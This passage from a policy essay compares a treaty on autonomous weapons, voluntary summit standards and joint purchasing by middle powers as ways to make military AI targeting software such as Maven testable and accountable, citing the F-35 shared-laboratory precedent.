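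Supporters of the programme respond that states which can't buy from the United States will turn to China. This is a serious argument about influence, but it matters for auditing only if Chinese suppliers disclose less than American ones, and no public comparison exists. After the June shut-off, a buyer might reasonably conclude that American policy will make these systems easier to obtain but not easier to inspect or keep.

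### Treaty, voluntary standards or joint buying

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons want rules that a change of government can't easily undo. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked the Review Conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate. The American record supports their concern about non-binding commitments. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor a year later, after a change of president.

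The ICRC's proposal would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons would in practice also require tests, because a state can't show that a weapon is predictable without measuring how it behaves. If the consensus rule keeps blocking such a treaty, supporters could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

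The most serious objection to this treaty is that it would not cover most decision support, including nearly everything Maven does when an officer approves the strike. The main suppliers might not join. States under threat may also leave. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic countries decided in 2025 to withdraw from the landmine ban because of the danger from Russia. A treaty that bound only buyers could still help them a little, since a Polish negotiator could tell a vendor that the law prevents Poland from accepting a system it can't trace. But the vendor might sell to someone else.

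Governments that prefer voluntary standards say that the laws of war already apply to AI, and that states should work out how to follow them. Their strongest argument is that the Political Declaration and the summit documents cover decision support. Officials can also revise these documents as the technology changes, whereas a treaty fixes a definition that may soon be obsolete. Horowitz and Kahn add that militaries mainly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that UN negotiations may stop reflecting what armies are doing.

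States face no penalty for ignoring the commitments they endorse at the summits. Endorsements fell from about 60 to 35, which shows how quickly support can shrink, even for commitments that require little. A testing standard might survive a loss of support if armies had already built it into their procedures, but no published evidence shows that the summits have changed how a middle power tests or buys targeting software.

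Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to continue without waiting for Washington or Beijing. The Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain have run the summits from the start, and they could use them to agree on rules and help less experienced forces. They could make the idea more concrete by also agreeing on what they will buy, with all of them insisting on the contract terms that Gupta proposes and sharing the cost of testing. Such an agreement would cover decision support and wouldn't need the consent of Russia or the US Senate. Five customers the size of Poland would be worth about $300 million a year to Palantir, so they would have more influence together than alone.

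The F-35 fighter offers a partial precedent. The United States refused to give the aircraft's source code to any partner, including Britain, which had helped pay for its development. But Australia and Britain share a laboratory at an American air base in Florida, where they prepare the data files that help their aircraft recognise threats, and Norway and Italy share another. By sharing laboratories, these countries gained some control over what their aircraft recognise, although they work on American territory and do not see all the code. A similar laboratory for Maven could let allies test its detectors on their own images while the company kept the detectors' weights secret.

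Joint buying depends on states being willing to refuse a product together. A country that fears an attack may accept poor terms to get the software sooner, and its partners then lose much of their bargaining power. Poland signed its own contract six days after the Geneva conference ended. Buyers also compete for chips and for Washington's favour. Even if an American company agreed to all their terms, it might still need an export licence to send them the test results.
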